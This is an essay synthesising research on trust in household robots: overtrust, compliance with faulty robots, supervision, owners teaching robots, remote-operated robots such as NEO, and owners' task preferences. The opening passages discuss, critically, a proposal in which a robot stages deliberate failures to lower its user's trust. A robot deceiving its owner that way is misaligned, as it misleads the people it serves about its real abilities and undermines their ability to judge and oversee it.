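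A stronger objection is that the plan deceives the user. It works only if people take a staged failure as real evidence of what the robot can do, and Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect a robot to deceive them. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) treats trust that a robot won't deceive its user as separate from trust in its reliability. Owners would waste time supervising the robot with bottles it could handle, and if they discovered the staged failures, they might assume a real one was staged too.

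Saving a glass would be a weaker excuse for deception by a home robot that can talk than it was for Chen's arm, which couldn't speak and had to attempt every object that the person didn't take. The home robot could tell its owner that it drops most glasses, or leave the glass on the table.

Later work has made trust one of the robot's goals. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested their method with 21 people in a driving simulator. In their example, the driver's trust in the car must never fall too low, and it must have at least a 50% chance of being 6 or 7 out of 7 on arrival. That goal makes sense for a car that deserves such trust, but a robot that is bad at handling glasses would also need an upper limit on trust.

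### Too little trust and too much

Undertrust means believing a robot is less capable than it is, and overtrust means believing it is more capable. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) judge overtrust by behaviour, so people overtrust a system if they use it beyond its actual capabilities, regardless of how they rate it in a questionnaire.

With the vase, overtrust is the worse mistake. Based on the earlier figures, leaving a poor robot alone with it loses nearly three times as many points as not letting a good robot try. With a sealed bottle, failure carries no penalty, so only undertrust loses points.

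### Going along with a faulty robot

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from experiments in which a robot tells people what to do. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues invited 40 people, one at a time, to lunch at the home of a supposed friend. The friend was out, and a robot received them. It worked properly for some participants, but for others it misread their choices and sometimes drove the wrong way. The robot then asked participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop and log in with a password it gave them.

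People rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy, but they complied with its requests about as often. The University of Hertfordshire press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants complied. That figure is probably a share of requests, because 143 of the 160 requests is 89.4%, while no whole number of the 40 participants gives that percentage.

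Compliance also depended on the request. In *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) report that 27 of the 40 people poured the juice. If people complied 143 times in total, they complied with 116 of the other 120 requests. Pouring the juice was probably the hardest action to undo, since someone can take letters back out of a bin. Salem's group found that people's willingness to comply depended significantly on whether an action seemed reversible.

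The participants' explanations suggest that many weren't considering the robot's ability. Twenty-six of the 40 said they were just following instructions, which Salem and colleagues call "autopilot mode". Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. People may be more careful with a real friend's letters.

Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a mock fire at Georgia Tech with 42 volunteers, most of them students, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a meeting room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Artificial smoke then set off an alarm, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door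 the volunteers had come in by.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half it had just guided badly. The other volunteers took part in smaller trials where the robot's faults were more obvious, and some still followed when it directed them towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. In earlier computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes.

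But people can follow the robot without trusting it. Washburn and colleagues report that only a third of the participants noticed the doorway they had come through. The others may have gone where the robot pointed because they saw no alternative.

Later studies have found that people obey robots less when they have other cues. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulated emergency in which people could follow the robot or a crowd running towards another exit, and most followed the crowd. Washburn's delivery robot led students through a library to a door marked as an alarmed emergency exit, and nobody opened it. All three people who saw the robot bump into the door thought it was malfunctioning. But the robot communicated only by beeping, so the students may not have realised that they were meant to open the door.

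*Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a student replication of Salem's experiment by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, found that people complied about equally with a correct robot and a faulty one. People with a faultier robot hesitated more and often looked to the experimenters for confirmation, particularly before throwing away a full bottle of washing-up liquid. The average ratings suggest that each group had only about three people, so the replication adds little evidence.

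People can also be less cautious with a robot when they are in a group. In an experiment by Serena Booth at Harvard, described in Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust*, a robot asked people to let it into a student residence. People on their own let it in 19% of the time, compared with 71% for groups. A family might likewise be less cautious together than any one member would be alone.

These experiments suggest that an owner who has noticed a robot's faults, and would report them in a survey, may still go along with what it does. However, none of the participants was supervising a robot's work, and pouring juice when a robot asks is different from letting a robot arm carry a glass.

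### Attention fades when failures are rare

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time fails about once in 20 attempts. As it improves, its owner has to watch more successes to catch each failure.

Ullrich and colleagues studied how a run of successes affects how often people check on a robot. They asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot during a four-week safari holiday. Each day, participants could go on safari, where they couldn't call for help, or take a dull drive to a village to check that the cat had been fed. They checked less as the robot's successes accumulated. In the fourth week, the robot failed three days in a row, and the imaginary cat died if its owner was on safari on those days. Seeing a demonstration of the robot's skills or reading other people's reports had little lasting effect compared with participants' own experience.

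Some of that decline in checking was reasonable. After 21 successful days, the formula used earlier for the vase gives an estimated success rate of 22/23, or about 96%. But a 1 in 23 chance of failure would still justify a car trip to check for anyone who thought losing the cat would be more than 23 times as bad as making the trip.

People can also keep watching but notice less. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the experiment, and then the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people working after the robot found 3.3.

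Both groups searched almost the whole of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people with the robot looked at the boards less attentively. An owner could similarly stand beside a home robot and feel they were supervising it properly, yet miss the vase starting to tilt.

A drop like that could change the right choice for the vase. Suppose an attentive owner prevents 80% of the losses. If a long run of successes reduced that share in the same proportion as in the circuit-board test, it would fall to about 63%, and supervising a robot with a 60% success rate would be slightly worse than declining. But people had unlimited time with the circuit boards, so the drop could be quite different when they are watching a moving arm.

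The robot itself may distract people from the danger. On another route through the library, Washburn's robot stopped beside an emergency exit, and the researchers later asked people whether they had noticed the door. Of the 14 individuals or groups whose robot only made sounds, 6 had noticed it, compared with none of the 6 whose robot gave spoken instructions. The numbers are small, but an owner listening to a robot talk may well pay less attention to its gripper.

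### Less than a second to react

An attentive owner can still be too slow to catch a vase in the 0.55 seconds it takes to fall. In simple laboratory tests, people take roughly a quarter of a second to press a key after a light appears. By then the vase has fallen about 30 cm, and the owner has 0.3 seconds left to get a hand under it. An owner would also react more slowly than people do in those tests, where they are waiting for one expected signal with a finger already on the key.

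Robot experiments provide little evidence on this question. Chen's online participants watched a video and chose whether to intervene, so their choices don't show whether they could have caught a falling glass. In *Help, Anyone?*, Bajones, Weiss and Vincze (2016) measured how long it took someone to start moving towards a stuck robot after it asked for help. Some times were negative because people who were watching closely set off before the robot asked.

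The paper's reaction-time figures for its two groups, 51.27 and 62.12, are average ranks from a statistical test, although they look like medians in seconds. No study cited here reports, in seconds, how quickly people stop a home robot or take over from it.

### Helping a robot that asks

Bajones and colleagues had 19 pairs of people build Lego models with a 140 cm tall robot that carried bricks and instructions between their desks. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. During the middle 20 minutes, every second journey went wrong. It lost its way, stopped short of the person or got stuck against an obstacle, then explained the problem and asked for a push.

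People helped the robot in all 112 failures, but this slightly overstates how willing they were, because one pair ignored several requests until an experimenter told them to follow the robot's instructions. The person who had last given the robot a command helped in 101 cases, and the person nearest to it helped in 89, and these were often the same person. If one member of a household starts a chore and then goes out, the person left at home may feel less responsible for watching the robot.

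The failures did not significantly lower ratings of the robot's intelligence or likeability, but people soon found its frequent requests annoying. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they would let the robot move around their home alone while they were away on a two-week holiday. Of the 38 participants, 11 said yes, 13 said no, and 11 would agree only if it navigated more reliably or someone else was there.

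Supervising this way is much easier than guarding a vase, because the robot detected its own problem, said what it needed and waited safely until someone came. People could work on their Lego in the meantime, so the result doesn't show that they would have noticed a failure the robot didn't report.

### How owners of cleaning robots intervene

Owners of simpler robots do much of their intervening before the robot starts. *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues, 2021) studied 24 Danish households with robots that vacuumed, mopped or mowed the lawn. Most owners had to clear the floor before each run or learn to leave less lying around. Some altered their homes by removing door thresholds, fitting longer legs to a sofa or building a fence to keep a mower out of a lake. One household forgot to clear the lawn, and the mower destroyed a towel and broke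 down.

Most households also monitored their robots remotely, through an app or a separate camera. One owner liked being able to see what the vacuum was doing but wasn't sure how this was useful. An app can alert an owner that a vacuum is stuck, and the vacuum will stay put until someone frees it. Remote monitoring would be far less useful if a robot were handling a vase, because the owner could see the vase tilting but couldn't catch it.

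A few owners were wary of letting the robot work while they were out. Three who were new to such robots did not start theirs remotely, which Schneiders and colleagues attribute to undertrust. Another owner, who had used a vacuum robot for a year and a half, ran it only when at home because they worried they had left something on the floor. That owner doubted the state of the house as much as the robot's ability. The caution was sensible, since the vacuum sometimes sucked things up in the children's rooms and stopped.

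In 17 of the 20 households with more than one person, only one person was responsible for the robot. In two of those 17, when the responsible person was out, their partner at home would message to ask them to start it. If a more capable robot made a mistake in such a household, the only person in the room might be someone who wasn't used to stopping it.

No household thought the extra work outweighed the benefits, and one owner found maintaining the robots satisfying. But the researchers recruited partly through Facebook groups for robot owners, so these owners may have been unusually enthusiastic. The participants also knew from experience what stopped their robots, such as cables, socks and high thresholds. Someone asking a robot to shelve a vase for the first time would have to guess what to prepare for, although moving the glasses off the shelf and putting a thick rug underneath would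 take only a minute.

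## Can owners teach the robot a new task?

An owner who doesn't want to stand beside the shelf every time can try teaching the robot to handle the vase. Based on the earlier figures, a lesson that raised the robot's success rate from 60% to 95% would be worthwhile if the robot used it at least six times. Whether an ordinary owner could give such a lesson depends on how the robot learns and how much data it needs.

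### What a lesson records

An owner can teach a robot by holding its arm and moving it through the task. The robot records its own joint angles and when the gripper opened or closed, so it doesn't have to translate the movement from a human body to its own. It may record little else. *Teaching People How to Teach Robots* (Cakmak and Takayama, 2014) used a two-armed robot, the PR2, which stored only the poses at which its teacher said "save pose" and later moved directly from one to the next. One participant hadn't expected that, and the arm hit the table. To get a vase over the lip of a shelf, an owner would have to save an extra pose above the lip.

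In teleoperation, the robot records the pairs of images and movements that a VLA policy trains on, with no human arm blocking the camera's view. But operators often can't feel how hard the gripper is squeezing. Beginners also tend to hesitate, and a policy trained on their recordings may learn to do the same.

Showing the task by hand is more natural, but the robot has to convert the human movement into one of its own. Sunday's sensor glove makes this easier because it matches the robot's hand. An ordinary video doesn't show how hard the hand grips, and the teacher's hand may hide the object during the grasp. A beginner might also steady the vase with a little finger, which the robot doesn't have.

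Owners can also correct the robot during an attempt by pushing its arm towards where it should be. This gives the robot examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which are missing from smooth demonstrations. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), the robot uses each push to infer what the person wants. If someone pushes it closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table. This is efficient when the push is accurate, but someone who means only to lower the arm may also push it sideways, and the robot could learn both changes.

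Verbal instructions give the robot steps and rules but no movements, so they work best when it can already do each step. This is why talking π0.7 through unfamiliar kitchen tasks worked. Beginners often leave out steps that another person would fill in. In *Interactive Task Learning for Social Robots*, Tyshka and Louie had 14 people teach a talking robot to be a hotel concierge, once by explaining the job and once by acting it out. Explaining made it easier to see what the robot had understood and to correct misheard words, but participants generally found acting it out easier and preferred it. The job involved only conversation, so people may feel differently about a task that involves lifting things.

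Owners may also misunderstand when the robot learns. Some robots learn during the lesson, while others collect recordings and train on them later. An owner whose robot trains overnight might repeat a demonstration all afternoon without knowing why the robot isn't improving. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) classifies systems by how closely teaching and learning are linked, and examines what happens when teachers misunderstand how the robot learns.

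### Beginners alone with a robot

Cakmak and Takayama asked 30 people, aged 19 to 70, to imagine they had just bought the PR2, and left them alone with it. Everyone had a one-page manual of voice commands. Ten also had a written tutorial, and another ten had a video of about three and a half minutes. The participants tried to teach the robot four skills: moving a pill bottle across a table, taking it down from a shelf, passing it from one gripper to the other, and folding a towel.

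| Materials | Skills taught, out of 40 | Average time for first skill | Average time for all skills | People who asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 30 | 12 minutes | 31 minutes | 8 of 10 |
| Manual and tutorial | 28 | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 of 10 |
| Manual and video | 38 | 4 minutes | 25 minutes | 1 of 10 |

The times leave out the five or six minutes that people spent on the tutorial or video. With those minutes included, the video group took about as long as the group with only a manual, but taught more skills. The tutorial was less useful, partly because only two of the ten people finished it. People had to practise each command as they read, and the robot often misheard them.

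These are good results for people with no training, but the task was easier than most household chores. A coloured dot marked where each bottle should stand, and the robot replayed its saved poses without checking whether the bottle was there. One participant had time to teach an extra skill that involved picking up a toy bowling pin, but the gripper knocked the pin over because it wasn't in exactly the same place as before. Another couldn't think what to teach such a robot at home, because most household tasks involve objects that aren't identical, such as fruit and laundry.

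### Examples that are too alike

A robot that can adapt to a different object still needs its teacher to choose varied examples. Belardinelli, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Train your robot in AR*, using a virtual kitchen that participants saw through augmented-reality glasses. Participants showed a virtual robot how to use appliances, for instance by heating milk in the microwave. The robot then asked whether the microwave could also heat similar things. It learned what each appliance does to food, and participants did not have to teach it how to move its arm.

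The researchers analysed data from 33 colleagues at the Honda Research Institute Europe, who gave 164 demonstrations and answered 463 questions. Toasting bread was by far the most common demonstration, probably because the instruction video had used it as an example. Those who demonstrated more appliances in their first session tended to teach the robot more (a rank correlation of 0.85 with its knowledge score). The number of questions answered correlated less strongly with the score, at 0.58. This is partly because the score rewarded coverage of different appliances and foods, but a home robot needs that coverage too.

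Twenty people tested what the robot had learned by asking it to prepare something, and it carried out only 23.4% of their requests. For 56.4%, it found no plan because it hadn't generalised far enough from its lessons. For another 11.7%, it had a plan but couldn't complete it, because movements for one appliance didn't work on another. (The article gives the total as 84 requests, but its percentages and averages fit 94.) People made 19 requests for something they had neither demonstrated nor answered a question about, presumably because they thought the robot could work it out. It found a plan for six of these requests.

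The robot could also learn the wrong thing from its questions. In one case, the robot asked only whether a microwave can heat an egg. One participant pointed out that a microwave can, though they wouldn't recommend it. An egg heated in its shell can explode. A home robot that learned this way would also need to ask whether something is a good idea.

Only 16 of the 33 people came back for a second session. Taking part was voluntary and the virtual robot did no useful work for them, so owners might persist longer. But these participants were comfortable with technology, and many had engineering backgrounds.

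Another common mistake is to teach a chore as one long demonstration. A recording of someone setting a table for two is little use for a table for four, but a robot that has learned to place a plate and a fork as separate steps can set a table for any number of guests. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability*, Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues examined whether people could learn to divide chores this way. In three-hour sessions, 28 people with an average age of 23 guided a robot arm through practice with blocks and then four kinds of task, including setting a table and dispensing medicine. They had to demonstrate each part three times so that the recordings captured some natural variation.

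After each of the four practice tasks, participants watched a video of how an expert divided it up. They divided later tasks into more reusable parts, taught fewer redundant ones and finished sooner, even though nobody had shown them how to divide the new task. Participants always got both practice and expert videos, so the study can't separate their effects. Those with experience teaching people didn't divide tasks significantly better. Participants never saw the robot use what they had taught it, so they couldn't tell whether a lesson had failed.

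### How mistakes affect the teacher

A robot will often fail in front of its teacher while it is still learning. In *How Do We Perceive Our Trainee Robots?*, Aliasghari and colleagues (2023) had 138 people teach a robot their food-preparation preferences online. The robot generally improved, but even a small error could significantly reduce trust, and larger errors at the end of training did more damage. Losing trust after a late error is partly reasonable, because the latest attempt is the best evidence of what the robot can do now, but one such error doesn't cancel out all the earlier progress.

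A robot's mistakes can also improve the teaching. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* that people spent more time teaching robots that made errors, and gave more detailed feedback on particular parts of the movement. An owner learns more from seeing a vase tilt as the gripper closes than from seeing it broken on the floor, because the tilt shows which part of the lesson to repeat.

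Taking part in the teaching might also make people trust a robot more. *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2022) describes a planned study comparing robots that appeared to learn by downloading a skill, by trial and error, from a person's approval or disapproval, or from demonstrations. Participants would watch videos of the training, then see the robot cut a banana with a large knife and pick out medicine, with a stop button within reach. The robot's final performance would be the same however it appeared to have learned. The researchers expected people to trust the robot most if it had learned from demonstrations.

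The completed study, *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues), didn't support that prediction. People's trust depended on how successful they thought the robot was, and the way it had learned made no significant difference. But the participants watched the robot learn and didn't teach it themselves. An owner who has spent a day teaching a robot may judge it more kindly. In *Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users*, people tended to prefer a robot that could learn and rated its capabilities higher even when it performed worse. A written tally of successes and failures would help an owner avoid overrating the robot in this way.

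### How much data a new skill needs

A short lesson can be enough if the robot only has to work where it was taught. In *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023), Shafiullah and colleagues recorded demonstrations using a cheap grabbing stick fitted with an iPhone. For each new task, they collected five minutes of demonstrations and spent about fifteen minutes adapting a model already trained on recordings from 22 other homes. The robot succeeded 81% of the time across 109 tasks in ten homes in and around New York. That would be good enough for shelving a plastic bowl, but it is only a little above the 75% break-even point for the vase.

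A skill that works in any room takes far more data. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, achieved success rates of about 90% on two tasks in new places with new objects. Four people collected the recordings for both tasks in an afternoon. If an afternoon is four hours, that is eight person-hours per task, roughly a hundred times the five minutes. The researchers also found that adding new places and objects helped more than adding demonstrations with the same ones.

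Companies' own figures are between these two or higher. Google DeepMind said in June 2025 that its Gemini Robotics On-Device model could adapt to new tasks with 50 to 100 demonstrations. When Physical Intelligence released π0 earlier that year, it reported needing 1 to 20 hours of data for a variety of tasks. Its newer model, π0.7, can do some new tasks without demonstrations. But these figures come from specialists who knew how to record useful data, so a beginner would probably need more.

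An owner can't record demonstrations in dozens of kitchens, but can vary them at home. If the vase always stands in the same spot, the policy may learn to reach for that spot, as OpenVLA and π0 did in simulation. Moving the vase between demonstrations, changing the lamp and leaving some clutter on the shelf would probably teach the robot more than another twenty identical recordings. Even then, the skill might not transfer to a holiday flat.

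### One success after the lesson

Suppose the robot shelves the vase correctly on its first attempt after a lesson. A robot with a 50% success rate would do that half the time. By the formula used earlier, one success in one attempt gives an estimate of 2/3, or 67%, which is too low to leave the robot alone with the vase. If all success rates were equally likely before the attempt, there is now about a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²) that the true rate is above 75%.

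The evidence is even weaker if the owner keeps trying until the robot succeeds, as a company can when it films a promotional clip. A robot with a 30% success rate has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. An owner who stops after the first success may remember only that the lesson worked.

It's better to test the robot with a plastic vase in a new position each time, including positions the owner never demonstrated, than to repeat exactly the same test. The PR2 could have picked up the pill bottle from its dot a hundred times and still missed it if someone had moved it a hand's width. If the robot fails only in positions the owner didn't demonstrate, the next lesson should cover those.

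### When the manufacturer does the teaching

Few owners will want to record 50 demonstrations, and 1X offers to teach the robot for them. In the launch announcement for NEO, Jang and colleagues explain that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't know. The operator is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and can see inside the home, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025), which draws on reports in The Wall Street Journal and PC Magazine. The session gets the chore done and gives 1X data it can use to train NEO.

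This arrangement suits the way these robots learn, because a practised operator should make fewer clumsy recordings than a beginner, and sessions in many homes would provide the variety that helped π0.5 in new places. The owner doesn't have to learn anything and gets the shelf tidied even if NEO learns nothing from it. But in Ai and colleagues' comparison, experts folding shirts by remote control failed in about one attempt in five, so an Expert could still break the vase.

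1X has made no commitment about how quickly NEO will learn. The company promises on its order page that an Expert will "help it learn new abilities", but doesn't say how many sessions the robot would need before it could do the chore alone. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that the company hasn't specified which functions will be fully autonomous. Buyers therefore can't tell how often they would need an operator.

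Independent accounts from 2026 suggest that people may often control NEO remotely. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) cites WIRED's report that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a July demonstration of NEO's new hands. In October, Компьютерра went further than 1X's own account and described NEO as a robot controlled by an operator wearing a headset. Oitzman suggests presenting NEO openly as a way for people to work remotely. The operator would then be more like a remote cleaner than a teacher, and the robot could be useful even if it learned slowly.

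The main drawback is privacy. 1X can blur people so that the operator doesn't see them, and owners can set no-go zones. But an operator putting away a vase still has to see the vase and the shelf, and will probably see any letters lying next to them. The rings around NEO's ears change colour while an operator is active, but this helps only if someone is at home to see them.

The company's statements about data are harder to reconcile. Bernt Børnich told The Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," and called this a "social contract" that buyers accept. Yet 1X says in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO, and that it neither sells the data nor uses it to build a profile of them. Both statements could be true if most owners stay opted in. But opting out of training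 wouldn't stop an operator from seeing the home during a session. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms*, dated 28 October 2025, also require buyers to confirm that they have read and consent to a separate privacy policy, so buyers would need to read both to assess these promises.

TechRadar also reports fears about what a remotely controlled robot could do in an empty house. One Reddit user imagined police with a warrant ordering an operator to search the owner's belongings. This is speculation, but such a robot, unlike a security camera, could open drawers.

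Neither the launch announcement nor the order page lists a separate price for Expert sessions. If an operator cost 1X $20 an hour, a household that booked an hour a day would cost it about $600 a month in labor, more than the $499 monthly subscription, which also has to cover the robot. Unless NEO learns quickly, 1X may eventually have to limit the sessions or charge for them. Owners who relied on an operator for the laundry would then have to pay more or do it themselves.

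Owners who don't want a stranger's help may have another option. According to the order page, they can also control NEO themselves through an app and a virtual-reality device. 1X presents this as a way to pilot the robot from anywhere and doesn't promise that NEO will learn from it. If NEO did learn from it, owners could demonstrate chores in the bedroom themselves and leave those in the kitchen to an Expert.

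## Which tasks do people keep from the robot?

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people which they would prefer for different household tasks: letting the robot work alone, teaching it first, having a professional steer it from a distance, or steering it in person.

The survey presented all four as versions of Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Participants watched a 90-second video of it doing chores, then read a description of each version. The autonomous robot could also start chores without being asked. The taught robot learned from the user's demonstrations, and the user could take over with a controller. A hired professional operated another version remotely, and the user operated the last one from any location. Participants ranked the four versions for eight scenarios. The researchers dropped two of the scenarios because those two had confused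 people.

| Tasks | Most preferred | Least preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Water the plants, fetch the mail | Autonomous or taught | Operated by the professional or the user |
| Feed the dog, play a board game with an ill mother | Operated by the user | Opinions split |
| Fetch medication after surgery, make a snack for a child with allergies | Operated by the user | Autonomous |

The more severe the possible consequences seemed, the more involved people wanted to be. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was. Half the participants said they ranked the medication and the snack as they did because the risk was high and they wanted control. One wrote, "I only trust myself here".

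Risk didn't explain every ranking. Some people liked the idea of a professional feeding the dog because it resembled hiring a pet sitter, and one thought a human operator would make the mother less lonely. About a third of participants had security or trust concerns about the plants and the mail, such as a stranger seeing their packages.

### Feeling in control

Yang and colleagues also measured sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. Participants answered six questions about each robot on a 5-point scale, and the researchers fitted a formula to the average scores:

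agency = 3.37 − 0.87a − 2.00t + 0.98at + 1.25r

Here a is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, t is 1 if a third party (the manufacturer or a hired operator) programs or steers the robot, and r is 1 if the participant trusts that third party. Each is 0 otherwise. The formula gives 3.4 for the robot the user operates, 2.5 for the taught robot, 1.5 for the autonomous one and 1.4 for the one a professional operates. Trusting the professional raises the last figure to 2.6.

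Both robots work by themselves, but the taught one scored a point higher for sense of control than the one the manufacturer had programmed. A third party's involvement therefore reduced people's sense of control more than autonomy did. Teaching may not account for the whole difference, because only the taught robot came with a controller for taking over, and only the manufacturer-programmed one could start chores unasked.

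Feeling in control also doesn't guarantee a good result. The virtual kitchen robot that Honda's employees taught carried out fewer than a quarter of their requests. A parent steering the robot could choose a snack without nuts but might still drop the plate. Some participants gave a lower rank to the robot they would operate themselves because they doubted their own skill.

The sample was small and narrow, with 21 participants recruited at an American university, 18 of them women and all between 18 and 34. They judged descriptions and had little experience of living with robots. They had to rank the four robots and could not reject all of them, so the results show how much control people want over a risky task but not how many would refuse to let a robot do it.

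### Conditions and prohibitions

People can also allow a task only under certain conditions. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five people aged 65 to 85 and asked each about 74 to 85 household tasks. For each task, participants chose whether the robot should do it now, do it later, remind them to do it or leave it alone.

One participant never wanted the robot to turn on the stove, calling it "a serious fire hazard". The robot could put away pots and pans unless the owner was asleep. Someone with a cramped closet was happy for the robot to put clothes away there, but only when they weren't nearby. Another participant wanted it to water the plants on weekdays but only give reminders at weekends, when the participant had time to enjoy the job.

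Participants often disagreed. One trusted the robot to mix cake batter, while another was particular about food and preferred to mix it themselves. Agreement between pairs of participants averaged 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A manufacturer therefore can't choose one set of defaults that suits everyone. Owners would also struggle to write their own rules, because covering these preferences would take about 76 rules for every 100 situations.

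Patel and Chernova built software to learn the preferences instead. The language model GPT-4 first rates how well each part of a task fits ideas such as "fragile" or "noisy". A small network, trained on one person's earlier answers, then uses these ratings to choose among the four responses. After 40 answers, it chose correctly 71% of the time. Most of its mistakes would have left a task undone, but 9% of the time it would have done something the person wanted to prevent. If a robot's planner proposed 20 such tasks a day, the software would make about two of these more serious mistakes.

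One person didn't want the robot to touch their pet, and the software missed this because its training examples included no grooming tasks. A ban like that, or one on using the stove, is too important to leave to a guess. A manufacturer could let owners set a few fixed prohibitions that block the robot's movements, and use learned preferences for things like when to water the plants.

In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a study of robotic furniture, participants often wanted the furniture to ask permission before it moved or closed a drawer. But they welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medication.

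### Three reasons to decline

An owner may decline a task because they doubt the robot can do it, because a failure would be too harmful, or because they want to do it themselves. A higher success rate fully resolves only the first concern. If the task is making a snack, for example, a higher success rate would make an allergic reaction less likely but no less severe, and it wouldn't help if the owner enjoys making the snack.

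Doubts about a robot's capability can change quickly. In *Older users' acceptance of an assistive robot* (Beer, Prakash and colleagues, 2017), 12 people aged 68 to 79 watched a PR2 robot work in a model home. It delivered medication, cleared objects from a table, and at first failed to turn off a light, then learned how. Before and after the demonstration, participants rated whether they would prefer a person's or a robot's help with each of 58 tasks. They became significantly more open to the robot's help with 18 of the tasks, when chance alone would produce about three such changes.

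The researchers had told participants to assume the robot could do every task as well as a person. If everyone had fully accepted that, watching the robot should have made less difference, so some people probably still doubted its ability. However, the study had no comparison group, and the novelty of seeing a robot may have contributed to the change. Even after the demonstrations, participants preferred human help with personal care and leisure.

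In *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024) asked 385 people in Hong Kong to make the same assumption. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 5 (only a robot), they favoured a human for 15 of 48 tasks. Deciding what medication to take scored lowest, at 2.11, while cleaning windows scored 3.76. Fear of serious harm may explain the medication score, since even a robot as good as a person would sometimes make mistakes. But people were choosing between a robot and a human helper, so a low score doesn't mean they want to do the task themselves.

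For *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, Ajaykumar and Huang (2023) visited and interviewed 11 people aged 67 to 94. Some wanted to keep tasks from a robot for reasons unrelated to how well it would perform. One man didn't want a robot to feed his dog because "it's my social interaction." A woman whose husband used to help her bathe didn't want a robot to do it because of the memories.

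Large surveys also suggest that how people feel during a chore matters more than how long it takes. Ray, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why Automate This?*, compared 1,949 people's ratings of how much they wanted a robot to do various tasks with national data on how long Americans spend on activities and how they feel during them. The time an activity took had almost no correlation with the wish to automate it (0.03). That wish was weaker for activities people felt happier doing (−0.36) and stronger for more painful ones (0.30). Among household activities, preparing food and drink took the most time but ranked last for automation, while cleaning up the kitchen afterwards ranked high. The ratings and the time-use data came from different people, so these correlations describe activities and can't predict what a particular owner wants.

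In the vase calculation, G is the gain from a success. If the owner enjoys a task, having the robot do it can make G negative. With G at −1 and a loss of 9 from a failure, the break-even success rate is 9/(−1 + 9), or 112.5%, which no robot can reach.

People show the same reluctance with software. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would hand to an AI that could do all of it. People who worried that handing it over would make life less fulfilling wanted to hand over less.

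### Keeping the decision, handing over the work

People often keep only part of a task for themselves. Some of Ajaykumar and Huang's participants would let a robot chop vegetables but not choose the ingredients. In Hong Kong, people favoured a robot for reminding them to take medicine (3.54) but wanted a human to help decide which to take.

This may explain why two studies seem to disagree about medication. Yang's participants ranked the autonomous robot last for fetching medication, but 9 of the 12 people who watched the PR2 deliver a bottle had a positive first impression. The PR2 didn't have to choose anything, because the researchers assumed it had already collected the right bottle. It found the recipient by a radio tag on a necklace. Eight of the 12 preferred it to bring the whole bottle instead of individual pills, and four of those eight thought this would be more reliable. The PR2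 group was also older and saw the robot in person, while Yang's participants watched a video.

An owner could therefore decline "sort out my tablets" but accept "bring me the bottle by the sink". The second request still requires the robot to pick the right object, which the robot arm in Sheidlower's tests failed to do with the tea and the salt, so the owner should read the label before taking anything.

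### The cost of declining

Declining scored zero in the vase calculation because the vase could wait. For someone who can't do a task and has nobody to ask, leaving it undone has a cost, D. An attempt that succeeds then both brings the gain G and avoids that cost, so the break-even success rate for an unsupervised attempt becomes:

p = L / (G + D + L)

Suppose the task is bringing dinner to someone who can't get up, with G at 3 and L at 9 as before. If going without dinner is a harm of 6, the break-even point falls from 75% to 50%. But a spill may also do more harm to someone who can't move away from hot soup. If that doubles L to 18, the break-even point rises to 67%. They may also be unable to step in, so supervising would protect them less than it would another owner.

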